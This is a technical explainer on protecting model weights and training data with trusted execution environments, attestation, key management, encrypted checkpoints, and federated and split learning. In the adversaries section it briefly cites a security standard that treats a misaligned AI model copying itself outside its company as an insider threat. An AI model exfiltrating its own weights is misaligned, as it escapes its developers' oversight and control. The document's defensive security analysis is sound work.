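# Confidential, federated and split training: protecting model weights and the data on users' devices

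## What has to be hidden during training, and from whom

A machine-learning model is a long list of numbers called weights (or parameters), and training uses examples to adjust them until the model's answers are good enough. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, yet many developers train on machines that belong to a cloud company. Much of the data they would like to use, such as hospital scans, bank transactions and the sentences people type on their phones, belongs to other parties. An ordinary training job exposes the weights to whoever runs the machines and the data to whoever collects it.

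Confidential training, federated learning and split learning are three ways to reduce that exposure. They protect different things from different people, so it helps to look first at what a training job keeps in memory and then at who might be able to read it.

### One training step and the copies it creates

Take a language model that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. A training step begins with the forward pass: the program feeds a batch of text through the model layer by layer, and each layer outputs intermediate values called activations. The program then compares the predictions with the real text and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the predictions are bad. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and works out the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. Last comes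 the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In its simplest form it is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that the developer picks. Then the next batch arrives. DeepSeek trained a model on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, according to Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters. That comes to more than 230,000 steps.

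Each training step needs a lot of memory. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a second, more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the optimizer state. For Adam, a common optimizer, that state is a running average of the gradient and another of its square. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 GB before it processes any text, including 420 GB for the two copies of its weights. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the more precise copy and arrives at a minimum of 840 GB.

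Activations come on top of this, and their volume depends on the data. Hugging Face estimates it in bytes as

$$m = L \cdot s \cdot b \cdot h \left(34 + \frac{5\,a\,s}{h}\right)$$

for $L$ layers of width $h$, with $a$ attention heads (parallel units that relate tokens to one another) and a batch of $b$ texts of $s$ tokens each. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 32 heads and one text of 4,096 tokens, the formula gives about 104 GB. Weights, gradients and optimizer state for a 7-billion-parameter model take 112 GB. In practice programs throw most activations away and recompute them when the backward pass needs them.

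An NVIDIA H100, a widely used GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so developers spread large jobs over many GPUs. These GPUs have to exchange values at every step, which is called collective communication. In the usual method of summing gradients across $N$ GPUs, each GPU sends $2(N-1)/N$ times the gradient's size, or 24.5 GB per step for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Weights can also move a lot within a single machine. A system by Yuan and colleagues trains models of up to 120 billion parameters on one GPU by keeping weights and optimizer state in the computer's main memory. It streams each layer to the GPU just before use and sends the gradients back afterwards. Anyone who could read the traffic between main memory and the GPU would see the whole model at least twice in every step.

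Long runs break down, so the program also regularly saves a copy of the training state to disk. The job can resume from this copy, called a checkpoint.

Some of these copies are worth more to an attacker than others. The weights, the high-precision second copy and the checkpoint each give an attacker the whole model. Activations and gradients are computed from particular training examples. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of that field, points out that someone who knows the previous model and one user's gradient can sometimes infer a training example. Gradients can also expose the weights, because a thief with an old copy of the model, the optimizer's settings and every gradient since then can compute the current version.

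### Fine-tuning and adapters

The usual way to adapt a large model to a specialized field is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller dataset. The steps are the same as in the original training, and full fine-tuning also needs the same amount of memory because every weight can change.

Adapters reduce the bill. The best-known kind, LoRA, rests on the hypothesis, which *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) sets out, that the changes fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix have a simple structure, so that two thin matrices can approximate them. The program freezes the original matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and trains only $B$ and $A$ in

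$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. $B$ starts at zero, so training starts from the unchanged model. As *How Low Can You Go* (2026) notes, this leaves $r(d+k)$ numbers to train per matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 8$, that means 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports adapter sizes for Google's Gemma-2-9B. Adapters with $r$ from 4 to 32 had 4.5 to 35.8 million trainable parameters, or 0.048% to 0.387% of the total. The larger ones fitted the training data better, with the final loss falling from 1.13 to 0.99.

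At two bytes per number, the largest of these adapters takes up about 72 MB, which a phone could upload. But the frozen base model, at roughly 18 GB, still has to sit in memory for the forward and backward passes. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason adapters do not solve the problem for smaller companies, which lack the GPUs to load the model and are reluctant to send private data to somebody who has them. In fine-tuning, the base weights and the data are often secrets held by different owners, and what the adapter has learned from the data may be sensitive too.

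### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

Encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network well. But processors normally calculate on unencrypted numbers, so a program has to decrypt the weights and the data before it can use them, and a training job uses them for the whole run. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group at the Linux Foundation, distinguishes between data at rest, in transit and in use, and notes that current practice often protects only the first two.

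*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists who can exploit the gap on an unprotected machine: the hypervisor (the software that divides a physical computer into several virtual ones), the host operating system, another customer with enough privileges, or a person with physical access. The list refers to inference (running a finished model), but it applies at least as much to training, where the machine holds the same weights along with gradients, optimizer state and the dataset.

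Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers, would close the gap by mathematics alone, but the amount of computation it needs is a serious obstacle for models of any size. Hardware protection is more practical, though so far engineers have built it mostly for inference. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research, who ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important measure in AI security. It notes that training pipelines handle material as sensitive as that used in inference, including checkpoints that took months of computing to produce.

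### The possible adversaries

The two assets that need protection are the weights and the data of the clients, which are the devices or institutions that hold private data and take part in training. Who threatens these assets depends on how the training is arranged.

A cloud operator has the easiest access to both the model weights and users' data, since its staff control the hypervisor and the building. Outside thieves have to break in first, and their skill varies enormously. The most capable are state-backed attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses this threat, assuming an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Very few projects need to plan for that, though a laboratory close to automating its own research might.

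Insiders can leak the weights without breaking in. An engineer at the developer may have good reasons to work with the weights every day, and could leak them by accident or on purpose. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself outside the company as a kind of insider, but their first draft contains no specific measures against it.

Training across many parties adds further adversaries. One is whoever controls the central server that coordinates the work, since they can inspect every message that clients send. Researchers call the server honest-but-curious if its operator follows the agreed procedure but tries to reconstruct private data from the messages, and malicious if its operator changes the procedure. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) assumes an honest-but-curious server, on the grounds that most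 deployed systems do the same and that clients can detect traces of tampering. That assumption seems reasonable when a large company with a reputation to lose runs the server, but less so when an intruder has taken it over.

Other clients are also a threat. A hospital that joins a shared project may wonder what a rival hospital can infer from the models exchanged during training. Finally, a phone's owner is no threat to their own data, but with full control of the phone they can read any weights stored on it, as can anyone who hacks the phone.

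### Three methods and who sees what

Confidential training runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed to prevent the machine's operator from accessing its memory. The hardware signs a report of which software is running there (attestation), and the owners of the weights and the data release their decryption keys only after checking this report.

In federated learning, the server sends the current weights to the clients. Each client trains on its own data and returns an update (its gradient or weight change). The server averages the updates into new weights for the next round. Google introduced the method in 2016 and has used it for the Android keyboard, among other things. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's newest version, in which devices upload encrypted data that only approved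 programs inside TEEs can open.

Split learning cuts the model in two at a chosen layer, called the cut layer. The client runs the first few layers and sends the activations to the server. The server runs the rest and returns gradients, which the client uses to update its layers. In the basic form, the client also sends the labels, the correct answers used to calculate the loss.

The table compares the basic forms of the three with ordinary training on a rented machine.

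| Method | Who can read the weights | Who can read the training data | What else may give the data away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on a rented machine | The developer, the cloud operator and anyone who takes over the host | The same people | The finished model |
| Confidential training | The developer; by design not the cloud operator | Only the program inside the TEE | The finished model: the method sets no limit on what it contains |
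| Federated learning | The server and every client that takes part | Each client, its own data only | The updates, which the server sees one by one; the finished model |
| Split learning, two parts | The server has most of the layers, the client the first few | The client; the server gets the labels | The activations and gradients at the cut; the finished model |

The labels in the last row are more sensitive for a language model than for an image classifier. An image classifier's label is a word such as "cat", but a language model's label at each position is the next token of the text, so a client that sends its labels has sent the text. Liu and colleagues therefore consider it essential to keep a language model's loss calculation on the client. A three-part arrangement does this but doubles the traffic.

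Federated learning protects users' data by sending the model to their devices. Any client can inspect the weights in each round it joins, and the finished model may go out to hundreds of millions of devices. This is not a problem for a keyboard model that was always going to ship on phones, but a company whose weights are its main asset could not accept it. Some commercial users also want to hide the model from the server. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) presents a protocol for them, but it still gives every client the full model.

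Confidential training is vulnerable at the point where the trained model leaves the TEE. *DLBOX* (Hur, Kim and colleagues, 2025) considers a hospital that rents out its scans to a startup, which trains a model on a cloud machine and receives the result. If the startup writes the training program and nobody else checks it, the program can copy a scan into the file it outputs as model weights. A subtler program could use a codebook in which, for example, the third bit of the model is 1 if a certain record was in the dataset and 0 if not. The TEE would run either program as written and hide the data from the cloud operator. Attestation confirms which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program is harmless.

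Hur and colleagues go further and argue that no training method can rule out leaks, because a useful model must contain information about its data. They offer no proof, and their argument doesn't show that individual examples must be recoverable, since a model can reflect general patterns in ten thousand scans without letting anyone reconstruct a single one. It does follow that some leakage is unavoidable and that the practical task is to limit it. Their system does this by accepting only training programs that treat every example alike.

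Programs written with good intentions can also leak training data. Language models memorize parts of their training text. Researchers commonly test for this by giving the model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it continues with the exact next 50, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. Encrypting memory doesn't prevent this leak, because the text appears in the model's ordinary answers. The standard remedy is differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change the result, and the developer has to build it into the training program. Daly and colleagues likewise make the program's author responsible for anonymizing whatever leaves the TEE in Google's system.

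## How trusted hardware hides weights while they are in use

A confidential training job begins with a file of encrypted weights on an ordinary disk. The cloud operator can copy the file but can't decrypt it. Training can't start until the machine has the key, and the owner of the weights will want evidence about the machine before sending it. On NVIDIA's current server systems, this evidence usually covers a confidential VM, which is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, and the GPUs attached to it.

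### Starting the machine and checking its state

The VM runs on an Intel processor with the TDX feature or an AMD processor with SEV-SNP. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of NVIDIA's sparsely documented system by intercepting the messages between its parts. They explain that each confidential VM gets its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the processor's memory controller uses this key to encrypt everything on its way to main memory, so somebody who taps the memory sees only ciphertext.

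The GPU boots in its own confidential mode. Several small security processors inside it start one after another, and the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The NVIDIA driver in the VM and the GPU's firmware then agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even when others can read the messages (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The two sides derive the keys for all later traffic from this secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100, most of them for bulk data, with separate keys for each direction.

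The next step is attestation, which *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes for both processors. On an Intel machine, the VM obtains a report containing measurements, which are hashes (short fingerprints) of the software that booted. A separate enclave on the same host signs the report with a key certified by Intel. Whoever relies on the report checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values.

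The GPU signs its report with a key that it derives at boot from measurements of its firmware and a secret that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture. Different firmware would therefore produce a different key. The verifier sends a random number that the GPU must include in its report, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. The report has 64 records of firmware and configuration. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, uses an NVIDIA service to check that they are all still valid, and downloads the expected measurements from another NVIDIA service. The GPU fails if any measurement doesn't match.

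The customer relies on NVIDIA at each of these steps, because the company makes the secret, signs the firmware and publishes the values that count as correct. Attestation can expose a cloud operator who has tampered with the machine, but it offers very little protection against a dishonest or compromised manufacturer.

### Releasing the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a white paper on running finished models inside TEEs, by an AI developer and a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular. It describes how the key gets to the weights. One key encrypts the weights themselves. A second key, which stays inside a key management service (KMS), encrypts the first. The exchange then goes as follows:

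1. The program in the TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and the hardware signs an attestation report that includes the public key.
2. The program sends the report and the encrypted weight key to the KMS.
3. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the software that the owner has approved.
4. The KMS decrypts the weight key, encrypts it again with the public key from the report and sends it back. Only the program in the TEE has the private key that opens it.

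The signed report has to include the public key because every message passes through the untrusted host, whose operator could otherwise substitute their own key and read the reply. When the job uses a confidential GPU, the check should cover the GPU too. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company's attestation service examines the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements before the VM receives any secrets.

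The protection depends heavily on who controls the KMS. The most convenient choice is the cloud company's own service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. The cloud company could also bypass the policy. A developer who runs a KMS on their own machine avoids this, but has to build and defend it. The third option is to run the KMS inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. The think tank RAND effectively requires this for its two highest security levels, which cover models whose theft would be dangerous. This option is also the hardest to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key.

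### What protects each place and link

Once the program has the key, it decrypts the weights inside the VM's private memory. The GPU cannot read that memory directly, so the driver re-encrypts the weights with a key it shares with the GPU and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a region of memory that the VM, the GPU and the host can all access. The GPU's copy engine fetches the data, checks it and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory.

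The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It attaches a tag to each message, and if anyone alters the message in transit, the tag no longer matches and the transfer fails. Each encryption also uses a number called the initialization vector. Sender and receiver both advance this number after every message, so an old message causes an error if an attacker resends it.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a faster alternative to bounce buffers for Blackwell, in which the GPU reads the VM's memory directly and hardware encrypts the link. But Gu and colleagues note that both Hopper and Blackwell still used bounce buffers with NVIDIA's driver version 590, and that Linux gained initial support for the new method only in February 2026.

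The driver also uses a command channel to send the GPU instructions and receive status messages. Gu and colleagues intercepted this traffic on an H100 and inspected the shared memory it passes through. The contents of the commands were encrypted, but most of the surrounding information was not, including the pointers that mark which message comes next. Someone in control of the host could follow the activity and perhaps make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The timing of large transfers also revealed their size. None of this exposes a weight directly, but the isolation is less complete than a customer might expect. The weights themselves pass through NVIDIA's closed-source software, so the researchers could only infer how they are protected.

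Sources differ on whether confidential computing encrypts the contents of GPU memory, partly because of loose wording. NVIDIA writes on its product page that confidential computing "encrypts and protects data during execution", which suggests that data in GPU memory is encrypted. The company's technical documents support a narrower reading. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) mention encryption between the GPU and its external memory chips for one product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, but not for Hopper or the B200. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how weights are laid out in GPU memory, states that high-bandwidth memory on Hopper and Blackwell holds the weights as plaintext for the sake of speed, because a GPU reads the weights on every forward pass and encryption would slow every access.

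The main memory of these data-center GPUs is access-controlled but not encrypted. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the protected region. Ordinary compute engines cannot write outside that region, and the copy engines encrypt whatever they move out of it. The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues read all 16 MB of an H100's register space from the host in confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. However, 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what they all do.

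Access control stops software on the host from reading the memory as long as the firewall works, but anyone who could attach a probe to the memory could read the plaintext. NVIDIA's defence against probing is to put high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues think that trying to open the package would very likely destroy the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such sophisticated physical attacks. External memory chips are easier to reach, which is probably why the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its traffic to them.

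**Between GPUs.** NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, matters more in training than the CPU link because gradients or weights cross it at every step. *CloakLM* describes it as encrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell, but NVIDIA's documents contradict this for Hopper. Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one VM and leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. NVIDIA removed the encryption to improve performance and extended attestation to the switches. Attestation catches tampered switch firmware, but a thief could still physically tap an NVLink connection, collect gradients, and use them to update an old copy of the model.

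### Two ways to include an accelerator

NVIDIA's GPUs have what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call native support, meaning that the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In principle, native support does not require a CPU TEE, because the KMS would release the key only to the accelerator and the host would pass along ciphertext it cannot read. But in NVIDIA's version the CPU handles the decrypted weights first, so both processors need a TEE, and a flaw in either can expose the model.

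The other design works with accelerators that lack these features. It bridges the accelerator to a TEE on the CPU, for example by letting only the TEE's processor cores communicate with the accelerator, or by treating the whole VM, including the accelerator, as the protected area. Weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this design "not airtight", and it still depends on other safeguards, such as isolated memory and disabled debugging on the accelerator. A bridged system may be good enough against a curious administrator, but it is a poor choice against someone with physical access to the cables. Native support seems clearly better wherever the hardware allows it.

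Besides NVIDIA, Graphcore has worked on native support, and Schambach and colleagues list its IPUs, a different type of AI processor, among accelerators with TEEs. A developer considering Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or AMD's GPUs should ask whether the accelerator itself can produce a signed report and decrypt its own input, because a confidential VM on the host does not give the accelerator either ability.

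### Three generations of NVIDIA hardware

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP | NVIDIA Vera |
| GPUs that can share one protected domain | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| CPU-GPU link | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers; direct link encryption planned | Encrypted |
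| NVLink between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Plaintext, access-controlled | Plaintext, access-controlled | Protected; NVIDIA does not specify encryption |

Blackwell's most important addition for training is encrypted NVLink, which took a while to arrive. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still limited each confidential VM to one Blackwell GPU. A user later confirmed in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s were working with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption. The GPUs contain dedicated circuits that encrypt at close to the link's full speed.

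Eight GPUs are enough to fine-tune many models but far too few to train a frontier model from scratch. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which the company lists as in full production, puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single protected domain. StorageReview reports that the rack encrypts data in transit on every bus. The CPU is an important part of this change because, according to NVIDIA's own comparison, Vera supports confidential computing and its predecessor Grace, used in the equivalent Blackwell rack, does not. These are the manufacturer's descriptions, and Gu and colleagues' independent tests covered only one H100 at a time.

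When a job runs across several servers or racks, the network traffic between them also needs protection. Network cards can normally read GPU memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA, but NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell. Without it, gradients sent to another server have to pass through the VM's memory, where software encrypts them first.

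### When the weights change

Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their white paper to inference, where weights only need to enter the TEE. An inference program has no reason to send weights out, so an auditor can treat any code that does so as a fault. A training program has to send weights out as checkpoints during the run and as a finished model at the end, so an auditor must confirm that each copy is encrypted under a key that only approved programs can obtain.

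A training program is also harder to approve. The white paper describes a generic loader that would run many models and rarely change, whereas training code changes constantly as researchers adjust the optimizer or the data pipeline. If the attestation covers that code, each edit produces a new measurement that somebody has to review and add to the approved list. Teams could reduce this work by keeping a small, stable program in charge of keys and output and running the experimental code under its control, but the boundary between the two would also need auditing.

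AES-GCM becomes unsafe if a key is used twice with the same initialization vector, so a long run risks using up the vectors available for its key. Nertney and Mandakolathur put the supply at $2^{96}-1$ vectors per key, more than any job could use. Yet NVIDIA warns in its release notes that in Protected PCIe mode the vectors can run out and crash the application, presumably because part of each vector is fixed. The mode cannot change keys during a run, so the remedy is to restart the VM. A job that lasts weeks therefore needs planned interruptions and dependable checkpoints.

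The white paper briefly mentions two ways to protect a model before it is ready for confidential inference. The developer can train on ordinary but well-defended servers, then encrypt the weights and destroy the plaintext copy, or train inside a TEE and encrypt the weights before they leave it. Only training in a TEE protects the weights during the run. It can also keep them from the developer's own staff, but only if the developer gives up the power to release the key to any program it chooses, which few organizations would do lightly.

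### What attestation proves

Attestation shows which software started on which hardware, but not whether the software is harmless, and that matters for the weights as much as for users' data. An approved training program that writes unencrypted checkpoints to shared storage will pass attestation and leak the model every time it runs.

Anyone who audits the code also has to confirm that the program in the TEE was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that the results are identical. Without this, whoever compiles the program could add a back door after the audit. The audit also has to cover the libraries and language interpreter that the program depends on. Auditing all of this is manageable for a small loader but a lot to ask for a full training stack, and most customers will probably rely on someone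 else's review.

Approval can also go out of date. If a developer discovers a flaw in an old version of a program but that version stays on the KMS's list, an attacker can start it, exploit the flaw and use the program's access to the key. The hardware will correctly report that the old version is running, but the KMS will still approve it until the owner removes it from the list.

Many companies manage cloud programs with Kubernetes. Schambach and colleagues describe how a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential VM that has already passed attestation and, with root privileges there, read whatever the VM holds. Their system measures the training or inference program separately, releases keys only to that program, and disables the functions that would allow copying its memory from within the VM. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup,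 so protection during a long training run depends on the software continuing to block access.

### An attempt at a standard

Developers currently have to work out their own rules for key release. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open standard for these rules, called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for model builders whose customers want to run or fine-tune a model on their own infrastructure. The builder signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets them.

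In the procedure Pogorelec (2026) describes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the program requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The CPU's report, and the GPU's if the conditions require one, ties together the challenge, a measurement of the program and a key for the reply. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the weight key for that one launch. This is close to the white paper's exchange, but the conditions are in a common format that different companies could use.

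OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests pass, but they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The demonstration and tests show that the logic works as written, but a builder would still have to test the actual machines. Even then, the broker cannot distinguish a genuine report from one signed with a key that an attacker has extracted from a chip.

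## Encrypted checkpoints and recovery from failure

A TEE protects what is in memory, but a long training job also has to write checkpoints to disks that belong to the cloud operator. An unencrypted checkpoint is the easiest copy of a model to steal, because a thief can copy the files without getting past the hardware protections described above. The thief might copy them from a backup, days after the job wrote them.

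### What a checkpoint contains

*DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the checkpoints of several Llama 2 models. The 7-billion-parameter model's checkpoint had 13 GB of 16-bit weights, 82 GB of 32-bit optimizer data and about 40 MB of settings and bookkeeping, spread over 156 files. The bookkeeping includes the seeds of the random number generators, which the job needs to continue exactly where it stopped. Seeds can also be sensitive, because some programs add random noise to hide each person's contribution to the training data, and anyone who can regenerate that noise from a seed can subtract it.

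For a model with 70 billion parameters trained with Adam, the size comes to

$$70 \times 10^9 \times (2 + 4 + 4 + 4)\ \text{bytes} = 980\ \text{GB}$$

for the 16-bit weight, its 32-bit master copy and Adam's two running averages. That is the 1,120 GB the job needs in memory minus the gradient, which the next step computes anew. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, gives 912 GB for a model of this size, which is the same amount if it counts in binary gigabytes of $2^{30}$ bytes. Somebody who only wants to run the stolen model needs just the 140 GB of 16-bit weights.

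Large training jobs fail often, so they need to save checkpoints frequently. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs for 54 days and had 419 failures, roughly one every three hours. MLCommons assumes that a job should save about 20 times between failures, which means one checkpoint every 9.3 minutes on a cluster of that size. Over 54 days, that would produce more than 8,000 copies of the model, and a thief would need only one unencrypted copy to steal the weights.

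### Saving and restoring under encryption

A protected job saves and recovers its state as follows:

1. The program in the TEE collects the training state from the GPUs, encrypts it and signs it.
2. The host writes the ciphertext to ordinary storage.
3. After a failure, the operator starts a new TEE, which passes attestation and receives the checkpoint's key in the same way as at the first start.
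4. The new TEE decrypts the checkpoint and checks that it is complete, unaltered and recent enough.
5. The program loads the state onto the GPUs and resumes training.

Even if each file is encrypted separately, an attacker could combine valid pieces from different moments of the run. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) presents a storage system for confidential VMs that prevents this. The system hashes every piece of a file, then hashes the hashes together until one value remains, a structure called a Merkle tree. Swapping any piece changes the final value, which the system keeps in a protected index of all files. The system doesn't hide file sizes, so an operator who sees 980 GB and guesses 14 bytes per parameter can estimate that the model has 70 billion parameters.

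The protection adds little time because the system encrypts one piece while the drive writes another. In a benchmark that saves a 105 GB checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the system wrote at about 6.5 GB/s, as fast as the standard Linux file system ext4.

Before the state reaches a disk, it has to travel from the GPUs to the VM's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* puts encrypted transfers at about 10 GB/s per GPU, so eight GPUs working in parallel would need

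$$\frac{980\ \text{GB}}{8 \times 10\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 12\ \text{seconds}$$

for the 70-billion-parameter model. This is an estimate, and it leaves out the disk writes, which can take much longer. At the 6.5 GB/s that Sommer and colleagues reached with a single drive, they would add two and a half minutes. More storage hardware shortens this a lot: StorageReview reports that a cluster with 30 data nodes wrote a simulated checkpoint for 1.25 trillion parameters in under 18 seconds.

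Maurya and colleagues point out that weights and optimizer state stay constant during the forward and backward passes, so a program can copy them in the background while the GPUs keep working. They tested this on ordinary machines. On a confidential machine, the copy would share the encrypted link with gradients going to other servers, so the gain would probably be smaller.

### Keys tied to a chip and keys held by a service

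Many TEEs offer sealing, a way to store encrypted state without outside help. The processor derives the key from the device's identity and the measurement of the running program, as *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes for small connected devices. The same program on the same chip can derive the key again, so nobody has to store or send it. Some TEEs can also tie the key to whoever signed the program, according to *Chimera* (2026). An updated version can then decrypt old files, but so can any other program the same developer signs.

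Sealing is poorly suited to training jobs because if a server breaks down, no other machine can read its checkpoint. A server could re-encrypt the state for another machine before a planned move, but not after it has failed. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) point out in *Dstack* that the root key in the chip also can't be replaced, so an attacker who extracts it once can keep reading whatever that chip seals, even after the manufacturer has fixed the flaw that exposed it. All three work for Phala Network and are promoting their own alternative, but their argument applies to any key fixed at manufacture.

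An attested key service, like the KMS that releases the weights at startup, stores the checkpoint key separately from the training machines. A job can therefore move to another server or cloud if the new machine has a genuine TEE and the right software. In Sommer and colleagues' tests, attesting a VM and giving it its keys took about 0.2 seconds, which is negligible compared with the time needed to load 980 GB.

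The drawback is that anyone who takes over the key service can open every checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways to run it on several machines. If each machine holds the whole key, the service keeps running as long as one machine does, but an attacker needs to compromise only one. If the machines hold shares of the key, an attacker has to compromise some minimum number of them, and the owner needs at least that many running to keep the service available. For weights worth stealing, splitting the key seems clearly better.

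### Replacing keys, deleting them and exporting the model

A key service can also change keys during a run, so that an attacker who obtains one key can read only the checkpoints encrypted with it. This requires the program to encrypt new checkpoints with a new file key. Replacing only the outer key that protects the file key is much quicker, but it doesn't help once the file key has leaked. Neither change protects files that the attacker has already copied along with their key.

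Deleting a checkpoint is difficult when somebody else owns the disks, because the owner may have backups. Deleting the encryption key makes every copy unreadable at once. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes an early design of Google's system that uses this method for data uploaded from phones. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google later automated key deletion with expiry dates.

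Expiry dates depend on a clock that the operator controls. Google's key service records the time and only lets it move forward. If the operator sets the clock far back, new keys have already expired and phones won't upload data. If the operator sets it far ahead, new keys aren't valid yet and the service deletes old ones early. The operator therefore has good reason to keep the clock accurate, though Cheu and colleagues concede that outsiders can't verify the deletion.

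The service also prevents a program from extending the life of data by saving it again. It releases the key for the input only if the key for the output expires no later, so training has a deadline. Daly and colleagues explain that if keys last 30 days, a program that starts after six days of data collection has 24 days to produce results. A developer protecting its own weights would worry instead about a key expiring too early, which could destroy months of work.

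When training ends, the model has to leave the TEE, and anyone who can approve that on their own can also steal the model. In Google's system, nobody gives approval at that point, because only the program named in the policy attached to each upload can release results. This works well for keyboard models that will be sent to phones anyway.

For secret weights, the program can instead encrypt the finished model under a key that the service releases only to approved inference software, so no employee handles the unencrypted weights. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this arrangement for a company that licenses its model to a customer. Anyone who can add a program to the approved list could then steal the model. Zhou and colleagues use a smart contract to control the list. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can enforce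 rules such as requiring several signatures. A company could get much of the same benefit by requiring approval from several people in different teams. In a joint project, the data owners should also be able to veto additions to the list, because a program that exports weights can also export their data.

### Why encryption does not stop a rollback

A valid signature shows that an approved program wrote a checkpoint, but not that the checkpoint is the latest one. In a rollback attack, an operator gives a new TEE an old checkpoint, which decrypts without an error. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) notes that authenticated encryption doesn't prevent this, and *Chimera* points out that TEEs, including confidential VMs, still don't guarantee that a program resumes from its latest state.

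If the weights are the only secret, a rollback mostly wastes computing time, although Sommer and colleagues point out that it could bring back a version with a known backdoor. The danger is greater with private data. Suppose a program computes a value $s$ from people's data and releases $s + z$, where $z$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. An operator who restores the earlier state repeatedly can collect $k$ results with the same $s$ and fresh noise each time. The noise in their average has a standard deviation of only

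$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

so a hundred repeats reduce it to a tenth. Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026), in *MammothDP*, describe this attack. The program may keep a privacy budget, a limit on how much it can reveal in total, but if the budget is part of the saved state, the rollback resets it as well.

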